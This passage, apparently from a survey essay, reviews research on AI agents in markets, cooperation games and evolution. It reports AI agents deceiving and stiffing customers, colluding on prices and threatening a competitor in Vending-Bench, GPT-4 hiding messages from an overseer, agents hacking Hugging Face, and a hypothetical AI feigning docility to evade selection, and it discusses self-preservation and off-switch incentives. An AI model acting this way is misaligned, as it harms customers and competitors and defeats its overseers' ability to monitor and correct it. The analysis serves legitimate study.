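How far any of this carries over to real markets depends partly on how alike the sellers are. Suppose each earns 10 a week while both prices are high, 6 a week once they compete, and 16 in a week when it undercuts the other. A seller that values next week's profit at δ times this week's will keep its price high if

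10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 6δ / (1 − δ),

which requires δ ≥ 0.6. A patient seller with δ = 0.9 would hold its price, but if its rival has δ = 0.5, the rival will undercut it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a more general model, where differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain. Real sellers also use different models, prompts and data, while most experiments pair an agent with a copy of itself.

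*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that nearly all the experiments involve two sellers, while both theory and laboratory studies of people indicate that collusion gets harder with more sellers. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, Δ fell from about 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four, so four sellers still kept more than half of the possible gain.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* cites some evidence from real markets, a study of German petrol stations, although it concerns conventional pricing software. In local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did. If the software had simply helped each station to price better, margins should have risen at least somewhat when only one adopted it.

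Sellers can arrive at high prices without punishing each other or doing anything else that resembles an agreement. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that prices can end up above the competitive level when sellers fit an inaccurate model of demand and then choose the best price according to that model. The paper also checks this result in a model based on the American rental market. Customers overpay with or without punishment, but a regulator looking for retaliation would find none among these sellers.

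### A year of running a vending machine

Sellers can also gain at the expense of the people they deal with directly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, created a simulation called Vending-Bench in 2025 to see whether models could pursue a goal over a long period. In the second version, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Its score is the money it has at the end.

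In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged about $8,000, compared with about $5,500 for the previous leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model had also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, reasoning that every dollar mattered. It falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else to get a lower price. In a version where several models ran competing machines, it persuaded its competitors to charge the same prices. Two months later, Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had behaved more aggressively, making a competitor dependent on it for stock and then threatening to cut off the supply.

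These episodes don't show that dishonesty caused the high profits. A refund of a few dollars makes little difference to a total of $8,000, and good negotiation and stock control may account for most of the lead. Testing this would require running the same model with and without permission to deceive. The prompt also told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and Opus 4.6 showed some signs of knowing that it was in a simulation, so it might treat real customers better.

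Even so, a score based on profit gives no reason to object to the unpaid refund. The model had direct alignment if the operator wanted only money, but not if the operator was an ordinary shopkeeper who assumed that "whatever it takes" excluded fraud. In that case, the model filled a gap in its instructions in a way that few human employees would. Either way, it lacked social alignment, because most people agree that sellers shouldn't cheat their customers.

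### Putting a price on the harm

An economist may accept all of this and propose a familiar solution, which is to make operators pay for the harm their systems do, so that serving the operator no longer conflicts with serving everyone else. Korinek and Balwit list the usual tools: taxes, legal minimum standards, bans, and a right for injured people to sue. They prefer a tax to a ban where an activity is useful but unregulated operators do too much of it. Competition law covers collusion between sellers. A tax would be a poor substitute for it, because the sellers could pass some of the tax on to the customers they already overcharge.

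For the unpaid refund, this reply works well. The victim can be identified, the loss is known, the law already covers the conduct, and the operator can probably pay. The penalty has to be large enough to make up for the cases that go unpunished. If one cheated customer in twenty complains successfully, withholding $3.50 from each loses money only if each successful complaint costs the operator more than 20 × $3.50 = $70. The operator must also be able to change what the system does. Korinek and Balwit say that rules for operators are sufficient only if operators follow them and their systems do what the operators want. A fine gives an operator a reason to fix a deceptive model, but the operator may not know how, and the model may not respond to the fine.

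Collusion is harder to deal with. In the United States and the European Union, the law against price-fixing generally requires some agreement or coordination, and sellers that arrive at high prices independently do not break it. The messages between the vending machines resemble the evidence in ordinary price-fixing cases, but the programs in the 2020 simulations left no messages. A record of prices may not help either, because high costs can also raise prices. A regulator with access to the software could repeat the test that Calvano and colleagues used, by forcing one program to cut its price and watching how the others respond. The regulator would still need a law that forbids what it found, and the test might not detect sellers whose prices are high because they misjudge demand.

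A charge also comes too late if the harm is larger than the operator's assets. A company worth $2 million has no more reason to avoid a $2 billion loss than a $2 million loss, because it cannot pay more than it has. Compulsory insurance helps if insurers can estimate the risk, which is difficult for harms that have not happened before. Liability also cannot work until the law assigns responsibility for what an AI system does. In *Governing AI Economic Agency*, Donnat treats assigning this responsibility as logically prior to other controls on AI systems in the economy.

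Donnat also proposes setting conditions on what a system can access, in addition to charging for harm afterwards. The danger depends on both the agent's design and its access. A system that plans well may be dangerous if it has access to payments and large amounts of computing power, but can do limited damage with neither. A marketplace could apply this to pricing software by admitting a program only after testing how it responds when a rival cuts its price.

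## Agents as members of a group that must cooperate

Testing how pricing programs respond to one another goes beyond asking whether each one serves its owner. Researchers who study cooperation start from the wider question of whether several systems and people, each with their own goals, reach an outcome that is good for all of them.

Systems that each do their job well can still fail as a group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions crawlers that download web pages as AI training data. Some competed so aggressively for the contents of small code-hosting sites that the sites went down. Each crawler was collecting data as its owner intended, but none could collect anything from a site while it was down.

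### What a group loses by not cooperating

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven AI agents play a public goods game, a standard model of such situations. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and share it equally, so an agent that contributes c tokens ends up with

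20 − c + 1.6 × (everyone's contributions) / 7.

The game is a social dilemma. An agent that contributes one token gets back only 1.6 / 7 ≈ 0.23 tokens, so it does better by keeping the token, whatever the others do. But each agent ends the round with 20 tokens if all seven keep everything, and with 32 if all seven contribute everything.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each member, from which no member can gain by changing its own choice alone. In this game, the only one is for nobody to contribute. Welfare is usually the total of the members' payoffs, which is 7 × 32 = 224 if everyone contributes everything and 7 × 20 = 140 in equilibrium. The price of anarchy compares the two:

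price of anarchy = best possible total welfare / total welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium.

Here the ratio is 224 / 140 = 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that the group loses nothing when its members act in their own interest. The ratio can mislead, though. In the full experiment, each agent also received 20 tokens a round to spend on rewarding or punishing others. This raises each agent's payoff to 52 with cooperation and 40 without it, which lowers the ratio to 1.3, even though each agent still loses 12 tokens when the group fails to cooperate.

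In this frame, the seven agents would be aligned if they all contributed and kept doing so, provided nobody outside the group was harmed. The members' goals are their payoffs. An experimenter can write these down, but an observer of real systems has to infer them, which raises all the difficulties of the earlier frames.

### One human and one machine

Researchers use "cooperation" for two different problems. In an assistance game, a human and a machine have the same goal, but only the human knows what it is. In cooperative AI, many agents have goals that partly conflict.

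*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the assistance game, in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, and the robot has to learn what that reward is from her behaviour. The robot should learn what she wants without copying her desires. For example, if it sees her making coffee every morning, it should learn that she wants coffee, without wanting any itself.

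In one of their examples, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. A robot that began with no idea of θ now knows only that she prefers paperclips, so it makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but a robot that understands this as a sign that she is nearly indifferent makes 50 of each, worth 50.

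So the person does better by teaching than by working efficiently on her own, which is what inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes she does. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later solved larger games of this kind in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In those games too, the human taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

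The same uncertainty can give a machine a reason to accept being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks that the action has a 0.8 chance of being worth 10 to her and a 0.2 chance of being worth −20. Its options are then worth:

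- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for her decision: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one

In general, if U is the action's value to a human who always decides correctly, waiting beats the next best option by

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) },

which is min{8, 4} = 4 in the example. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

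This incentive is weaker if the human makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting is worth 8 − 12ε, which beats acting at once only if ε is below a third. If the robot puts the chance of harm at 0.02 instead of 0.2, waiting is better only if she is wrong less than 4% of the time. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human errs with probability ε, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

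The robot therefore defers only while it has doubts. A robot that is wrongly certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting, even though it is the robot that most needs an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also claim that AI misalignment comes entirely from designers' inability to state the right reward, since they could program it in if they knew it. The video-game agents that ran past the coin are evidence against this, because their reward was correct. The assistance game describes how a machine with the right kind of uncertainty would behave, but someone would still have to train a machine to have that uncertainty.

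### Three ways for faithful agents to fail

Assistance games have one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the case of a robot serving several people with competing aims for later work. That case is closer to the subject of cooperative AI, which studies how AI could help people, AI agents, or mixtures of both to solve cooperation problems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Allan Dafoe and colleagues, 2020) set out an early research agenda for the field. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides what can go wrong into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

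Miscoordination occurs when agents want the same thing but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Each model would have worked well in its own country, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

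Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other. It need not involve hostility. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This is convenient for one user, but if everyone's assistant does it, the restaurants fill up with bookings that nobody will use. Making the assistants more faithful to their users would not help, because the users' interests diverge.

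Collusion is cooperation that someone else has reason to prevent. Pricing programs that collude to keep prices high serve their sellers faithfully at customers' expense. Collusion could also undermine safety methods that use one AI system to check another. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. The experimenters had told the models to hide the messages, so the result shows that they can do this, not that they are inclined to. Unlike the pricing programs, two systems that conceal things from the company that runs them both are not serving it faithfully, so their collusion also involves ordinary misalignment.

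Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating. But they think conflict and collusion may get worse as systems become more capable, because an agent that is better at pursuing its own goal may do more damage to everyone else's goals.

### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could manage a shared resource. In one version of its simulation, which is called GovSim, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses permanently. Together, the agents can therefore catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. The other versions use a pasture or a river instead of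 a lake.

The researchers ran each of fifteen models 15 times, for up to twelve simulated months. GPT-4o had the highest success rate, keeping the resource going for the full year in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%, and most of the models never did. The smaller ones typically exhausted the resource in the first month. When a selfish newcomer joined an established group of GPT-4o agents, the share of runs in which the resource lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%.

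These models are now obsolete, but it still matters why they failed. They may have been greedy, or they may not have foreseen the effects of their catches. Piatti and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because groups survived longer when the prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. They describe this as a form of moral reasoning. But the prompt, quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also told each agent the largest catch that would not shrink the stock. Agents no longer had to calculate this themselves, so the improvement need not have come from moral reasoning. Discussion also reduced overuse by 21%.

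### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models that reason at length before answering cooperated less well than other models in a public goods game. This is the opposite of what we would expect if poor foresight caused the collapses. The agents played 15 rounds, and in each round chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Punishing someone cost 1 token and took 3 from the target. The prompts described the rules and the history but set no goal.

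| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 39.8 |

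Every reasoning model contributed less on average than every conventional one. But o3-mini contributed more and earned less when it reasoned more. At high reasoning effort, it earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Only punishment can explain this, because contributions increase the group's total and rewards only move tokens between members. So with more reasoning, o3-mini became more cooperative as measured by its contributions, but not as measured by the group's earnings.

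The models in the table also differ in ways other than how much they reason. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing GPT-4o with itself in a single-round public goods game with four players. In 100 trials per condition, GPT-4o cooperated much less often when the researchers made it reason step by step, and less often when they had it reconsider its decision.

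This is good evidence that reasoning can reduce cooperation, but a game played only once is where we would most expect it to. A selfish player does best by keeping the money, and working through the payoffs makes that easier to see. In GovSim, even a purely selfish agent has a reason to leave fish in the lake, so better reasoning could help cooperation there. The safer conclusion is that reasoning alone does not make a model cooperative.

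An agent that faces copies of itself might also reason differently. In the game with seven players, a token returns 0.23 to its contributor if the others' choices are independent. If the other six will do whatever this agent does, contributing one token adds seven to the pool, and the agent gets back 1.6. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems will often meet very similar ones. In *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, Samoylenko tested a related idea by prompting agents to consider what would happen if others followed the same rule. In a game about shared computing resources, language models could reason this way, with some benefit, but the results were sensitive to the wording, and weaker models sometimes seemed to do better. An agent that reasons this way among agents that do not will contribute to their gains and get back less than it gave.

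### From four agents to hundreds

Asking a model for every move is too expensive in large groups, so Willis and colleagues had three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) write strategies and turn them into code. Some prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy that puts the group first, and others for a "Selfish" one that puts the agent first. This produced 9,216 strategies for three games. The games were a public goods game, a game in which half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, and a commons like the lake. In the commons, players who show restraint for 19 rounds and take everything in the last collect 42 units each, while players who all grab at once get 4 each and destroy the resource. The ratio of these payoffs, called the price of anarchy, is 10.5.

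The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with better results. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the populations looked like this, on a scale where 0% is the lowest possible welfare and 100% the highest:

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Selfish users | Welfare, groups of 64 | Selfish users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 60% | 4% | 89% |
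| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 82% | 23% | 91% |
| Commons | 91% | 44% | 15% | 81% |

Willis and colleagues think chance protects the small groups in the public goods game and the commons. If half the users are Collective, one in sixteen groups of four will contain only Collective users. Such groups do well, and other users copy them. A group of 64 would almost never contain only Collective users.

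Collective strategies did not always produce the best outcome for the group. In groups of 64, Gemini's strategies for the commons achieved only about half the possible welfare, even when all of them were Collective. In the disaster game, groups with mostly Collective strategies contributed more than they needed to.

The agents in these simulations were anonymous, could not talk and had no reputations, and users copied one another based only on results. The simulations show what competition does without the institutions people normally use to restrain it. GovSim's results suggest that communication alone could help restrain it. Other recent work varies the setting. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports self-defeating overuse by language-model agents that share an energy supply, and uses an ideal planner to check whether sustained use was possible. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026)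 gives one agent the right to take everything the others leave.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system tried to seize power, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

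They first give two reasons why these institutions serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the institutions also depend on people. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%, so firms have to employ people and make things that people want. Someone who buys a cup of coffee benefits from the work of many farmers, drivers and baristas who were working mostly for their own benefit.

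If AI systems could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, institutions would no longer depend on people in this way. People would also lose much of their deliberate influence, because strikes achieve little when an employer has other labour, and people without wages have less to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the process harder to stop.

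Each step could be profitable for whoever takes it, as in the public goods game. A firm that replaces its workers saves all of their wages but loses only the small part that they spent on its products. Firms that keep their workers risk losing to competitors that replace theirs. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people stay prosperous but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, people cannot afford land, energy or other necessities because AI systems outbid them.

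*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people slowly lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because the process could interrupt itself. For instance, people who have lost their jobs can still vote, and companies that lose customers have less to invest. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that economic power also shapes politics, so voters may find it harder to act the longer they wait, but they do not show that voters would act too late.

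A different objection is that if every AI system obeys its owner, some person is still in charge. Most people might lose influence, but they would lose it to other people, a problem with familiar remedies such as taxes and antitrust law. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition would push owners to hand over real control, because AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely. This reply is convincing for firms in a highly competitive market, but less so for a monopoly or a powerful state, which could slow down without losing its position.

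It is also unclear whether states serve their citizens mainly because they need citizens' labour. Norway receives a large income from oil and still answers to its voters, but it is only a partial counterexample because most Norwegians also work and pay taxes. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that aligning each AI system with its owner would not guarantee a good outcome for society, but a much weaker case that a bad outcome is likely.

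### Who is in the group?

A group can also cooperate well on something harmful, as hundreds of AI agents did when they took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face in 2026. A measure of how well agents achieve their shared goal would have counted their success as a good result unless it also included the people they attacked.

GovSim leaves people out in a less obvious way. In the river version, the agents own factories, and each pallet of goods they produce pollutes 1% of the water. The remaining clean water then doubles each month, up to the whole river. The agents achieve perfect efficiency by producing 50 pallets a month, which pollutes half the river each time. The score would be the same if a town downstream drank the water, so the agents could harm the town and still score perfectly. Researchers could add the town's losses to the total, but they would have to decide how to weigh a resident's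 health against a pallet of goods.

Even among the agents a researcher does count, high total welfare can be shared unequally. In the disaster-prevention game, total welfare is highest when exactly half the group contributes, but each contributor then gets 2 units per round while each free-rider gets 3.

Groups can also change who belongs to them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in a version of GovSim wrote their own laws as short computer programs and voted on them. In one setting, the fishery could not support all five through fishing alone. The agents readily drafted laws to remove a member but almost never passed them. Removing one might have let the other four survive, and a researcher who averaged welfare over the current members could then have recorded the expulsion as an improvement.

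## Agents as living and evolving systems

The agents that drafted laws to expel a member were trying to keep a fishery going. Biologists similarly ask what a living thing has to do to keep going. Their answers concern how an organism maintains itself, which variants spread through a population, and how well a population survives a shock.

These answers can differ for the same system. Suppose a bank serves its customers with thousands of copies of one chatbot. The bank pays for the servers regardless of what the chatbot writes, so the chatbot does nothing to maintain itself and, by that standard, has no goals of its own. But if the bank keeps whichever version ends conversations soonest, later versions will get better at ending conversations, as though that were their goal. The service as a whole is fragile because every copy has the same flaws.

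### Goals that come from staying alive

In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a living thing as a network of processes that keeps producing its own parts. They called this autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell, for example, builds its own membrane.

Autopoiesis alone only distinguishes living from dead. A bacterium with an hour's food left is as alive as one with a week's, so autopoiesis can't explain why running low is bad for it. In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed that an organism must also be adaptive, meaning that when it drifts toward the limits of what it can survive, it responds before reaching them. Its goal is then to stay within those limits. No observer has to choose that goal, because the limits follow from how the organism works.

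In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) judged ChatGPT and similar systems by the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran helped formulate in 2009. Their main example of an agent is again the bacterium swimming toward food.

| Condition | Bacterium | Language model | Model with memory, plans and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustains itself as an individual | Its metabolism rebuilds the cell | Engineers build it and keep it running | Same as the model alone |
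| Generates its own norms | Sugar feeds it and poison breaks it down | Developers choose what training rewards | Same as the model alone |
| Is the source of its activity | It swims toward the sugar | It responds to a prompt | Partly, because its earlier output steers what it does next |

Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. Stored notes and plans can make a model less dependent on the next prompt, but they don't give it anything to lose, so the first two rows stay the same.

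They offer as evidence that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look. This is out of date, since models that reason at length now often stop and correct themselves. Their argument still holds, because a system can find mistakes without being affected by the ones it misses, as a spellchecker does.

It is less clear why every norm should come from a risk of breaking down. A chess player wants to win even though losing doesn't endanger her. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that people also sustain themselves as networks of habits. One of the two identifies as a philosopher and maintains that identity by doing philosophy, so a badly written page is a failure for him. This answer fits people, but it also makes machines harder to exclude. A model with long-term memory could develop habits that its own notes reinforce, and showing that these habits don't count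 would take a further argument.

### If an AI system paid its own bills

A coding agent could take freelance jobs and rent its server with the money. If it stopped earning, it would stop running. Models in Vending-Bench already pay a daily fee and go out of business if they can't, but bankruptcy there ends the simulation and doesn't change the model.

Earning the rent on its server would clearly make the agent more of a source of its own activity. To show that it also had norms of its own, an experimenter would have to test whether its need for money governs what it does. The experimenter could offer it well-paid work that conflicts with its instructions, once when its account is nearly empty and once when it is full. An agent that accepts only when its account is nearly empty is adjusting its conduct to its own survival. If the experimenter then makes the server free and the agent goes on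 hoarding money, it probably wants money for some other reason.

It would still be doubtful whether the agent sustains itself as an individual. Its dependence on people for chips and electricity doesn't settle the question, since animals depend on plants for oxygen. A stronger objection is that the file containing its trained weights would survive on a disk after the server shut down. Bacterial spores also survive for years without activity, but earlier bacterial activity made the spore, whereas a company made the file. This objection would be much weaker if the agent also retrained its own weights and replaced its failing servers. Barandiaran's account doesn't require the self-sustaining processes to be chemical.

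A system like this would be aligned if whatever keeps it going is compatible with the interests of the people around it. This standard can reveal dangers that don't show up in a record of good work. For example, two freelance agents might both do every job honestly while they have plenty of money, but only one would defraud a client to pay the rent.

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) thinks any generally intelligent agent will have a drive for self-preservation, because an agent without one could not succeed in a dangerous world. He concludes that we should expect such agents to behave no better than well-behaved people and trained animals. The agents' behaviour should almost always be acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

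Animals are poor evidence for the first claim, since they all descend from ancestors that survived long enough to breed. An AI system can be restored from a backup, so it could be useful in a dangerous world without caring whether anyone switches it off. "Almost always" is also a looser standard for software than for a person. A model that handles a billion requests a day and behaves acceptably in 99.99% of them will misbehave 100,000 times a day.

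### Degrees of agency

The biologist Michael Levin attributes goals much more widely, arguing that cells and tissues have them and that agency comes in degrees. In one experiment, his group produced tadpoles with their eyes, jaws and nostrils in the wrong places. The organs moved along unusual paths as the animals matured, and most of the tadpoles became frogs with fairly normal faces. Assuming that the tissue works toward a frog's face predicts this better than assuming that each organ follows a fixed list of movements.

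Levin places systems on a scale of persuadability, according to the easiest way to change what they do. A mechanic has to rebuild a wind-up clock. Turning a thermostat's dial changes its goal without any rewiring. An owner can train a dog with rewards, and a person may respond to a good reason. A language model ranks high on this scale because a sentence in its prompt can change what it does for the next hour.

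Barandiaran and Almendros could accept all these observations. They ask whose norms a system follows, while Levin asks which methods of influence work on it, and a language model can be easy to persuade without having norms of its own. Levin's question is more useful to someone who has to control a system today. But alignment requires more than persuadability, because a model that its owner can redirect with a sentence may also let a thief redirect it.

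Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, attributes goals more widely still. It describes a system as having a model of what it will observe, and as acting to make its observations fit. The quantity it minimises is variational free energy:

F = Σ q(s) [ log q(s) − log p(o, s) ].

Here *o* is what the system observes, *s* is a possible hidden cause, *p* is the system's model of how causes and observations are related, and *q* is its current belief about the cause. F is never lower than −log p(o), a measure of how surprising the observation is. A system can reduce F by changing its beliefs to fit the world or by changing the world to fit its expectations.

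Suppose we describe a thermostat as expecting the room to be at 20°C with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1. A cold room then has a surprise of −log 0.1 ≈ 2.30. When the heating warms the room to 20°C, the surprise falls to −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11. In this description, the thermostat's goal is a strong expectation that it acts to fulfil.

In *A Natural History of Agency*, Hallgren (2025) assumes that all persistent systems minimise free energy. He reasons that selection favours fitness, fitness amounts to accurate prediction, and accurate prediction amounts to low free energy. The step from fitness to accurate prediction is weak. Many parasites have thrived despite losing their ancestors' sense organs, a loss that presumably made them worse at predicting their surroundings.

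There is also an old objection that an animal trying to avoid surprise should sit in a dark, quiet room. Defenders reply that animals expect to eat and move about, so the room would soon surprise them. This seems right, but then the expectations explain all of the behavior, and an observer can nearly always find some that fit. The same problem arose with utility functions over whole histories. Barandiaran and Almendros say of their own approach that some researchers have drawn parallels with active inference, but others have raised severe objections to treating the two as one theory.

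Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, want a test for agency that depends less on the observer. They object that if agency depends on a frame of reference, it is a property of the perspective, not the system. They distinguish systems that merely react, systems that have internal states but always process information by the same rule, and systems whose own activity changes the rule. They propose that only systems of the third kind can be agents, though changing their own rule is not enough to make them agents.

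Applying their test still requires choosing a frame. As in Kenton and colleagues' causal test, a language model fails if the rule is its fixed weights, but may pass if the rule includes the text so far. Kagan and colleagues also list the on/off thermostat as merely reactive and the "bang-bang" thermostat as a system with internal states, although both names describe the same kind of device.

### How a small advantage spreads

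Bacteria exposed to antibiotics can look like an army, although no bacterium knows of any plan. Some cells die in ways that protect the colony, some share resistance with their neighbours, and others lie dormant until the danger has passed. Hallgren describes how evolutionary biologists model such populations with very simple individuals and explain the apparent strategy by differences in how fast each type spreads.

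The basic tool is the replicator equation. If x_i is the share of the population that belongs to type *i*, and f_i is that type's growth rate, then

dx_i/dt = x_i ( f_i − f̄ ),

where f̄ is the average growth rate of the whole population. A type's share grows if it does better than average and shrinks if it does worse.

Suppose users copy one variant of an AI assistant 10% more per round than the others, and that it starts with a tenth of the population. After one round its share is 0.1 × 1.1 / (0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 10.9%. The ratio of its copies to all others starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. After 23 rounds the ratio is 8.95 to 9, just short of half the population. After 24 it is 9.85 to 9, or 52%, and after 50 the variant has 93% of the population, without anyone needing to intend or notice the change.

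The variant could have spread without trying to. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), distinguishes two ways in which biologists use the language of agency. They may treat an organism as the agent, as when they say that a squirrel buries nuts so that it can eat in winter. Or they may treat natural selection as the agent, as if it were choosing among traits. Selection can favor a trait that serves no goal of the organism that carries it.

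Okasha thinks it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent only if its traits work together toward a common end. The t-haplotype, a stretch of DNA found in house mice, is an exception to that unity. Most genes pass to half of a mouse's offspring, but the t-haplotype passes to about 90% of the offspring of a male with one copy. Selection within the male's sperm favours it, though it does the mouse no good, and males with two copies are sterile or die before birth.

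The bank's chatbot could be like the squirrel or like the mouse. Its conversations get shorter because the bank keeps the fastest versions. Finding out whether any version pursues short conversations would take a separate test, such as rewarding long ones for a while.

### Would selection make AI systems selfish?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that selection will shape AI systems whatever their designers intend. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents are likely to meet all three, because companies adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones and use more of whatever works. Traits can spread without exact copying. Google's Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer, for instance, and Microsoft's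 current browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

His other premise is that selfish agents will tend to win. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. Genes for this behaviour spread without the lions intending to spread them. Similarly, if one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options, so it will generally do better and other companies will copy it. Even if some developers build considerate agents, Hendrycks expects less considerate ones to outcompete them.

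Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet it has produced many gentle and obedient dogs, because breeders often kill aggressive ones or keep them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks moves from this broad sense of natural selection to a narrower one, in which nobody is in charge and which tends to produce selfish animals.

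They also distinguish selfish genes from selfish individuals. One could say that a spaniel's genes manipulate people into breeding more spaniels by giving the dogs floppy ears. That is true in a sense, but it doesn't make the spaniel any more selfish.

The replicator equation can be used to calculate how much selection developers need to apply against an unwanted variant. Suppose the variant has a growth factor of 1.1 and its competitors have a growth factor of 1. If developers remove a fraction *d* of the variant's copies each round, its growth factor falls to 1.1 × (1 − *d*), and it loses ground once *d* is above 1/11, or about 9%. A fairly weak filter can therefore reverse a 10% advantage, provided that the developers can recognise the variant.

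That proviso is the main difficulty. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI system that understands how people are selecting it and pretends to be docile. They reply that the system must already be selfish to have a motive for pretending, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This answers the argument that selection *creates* selfishness. It is a weaker answer to the worry that selfishness could arise in another way, such as through a flaw in training, and that easily fooled testers would then fail to remove it. They acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out such a catastrophe.

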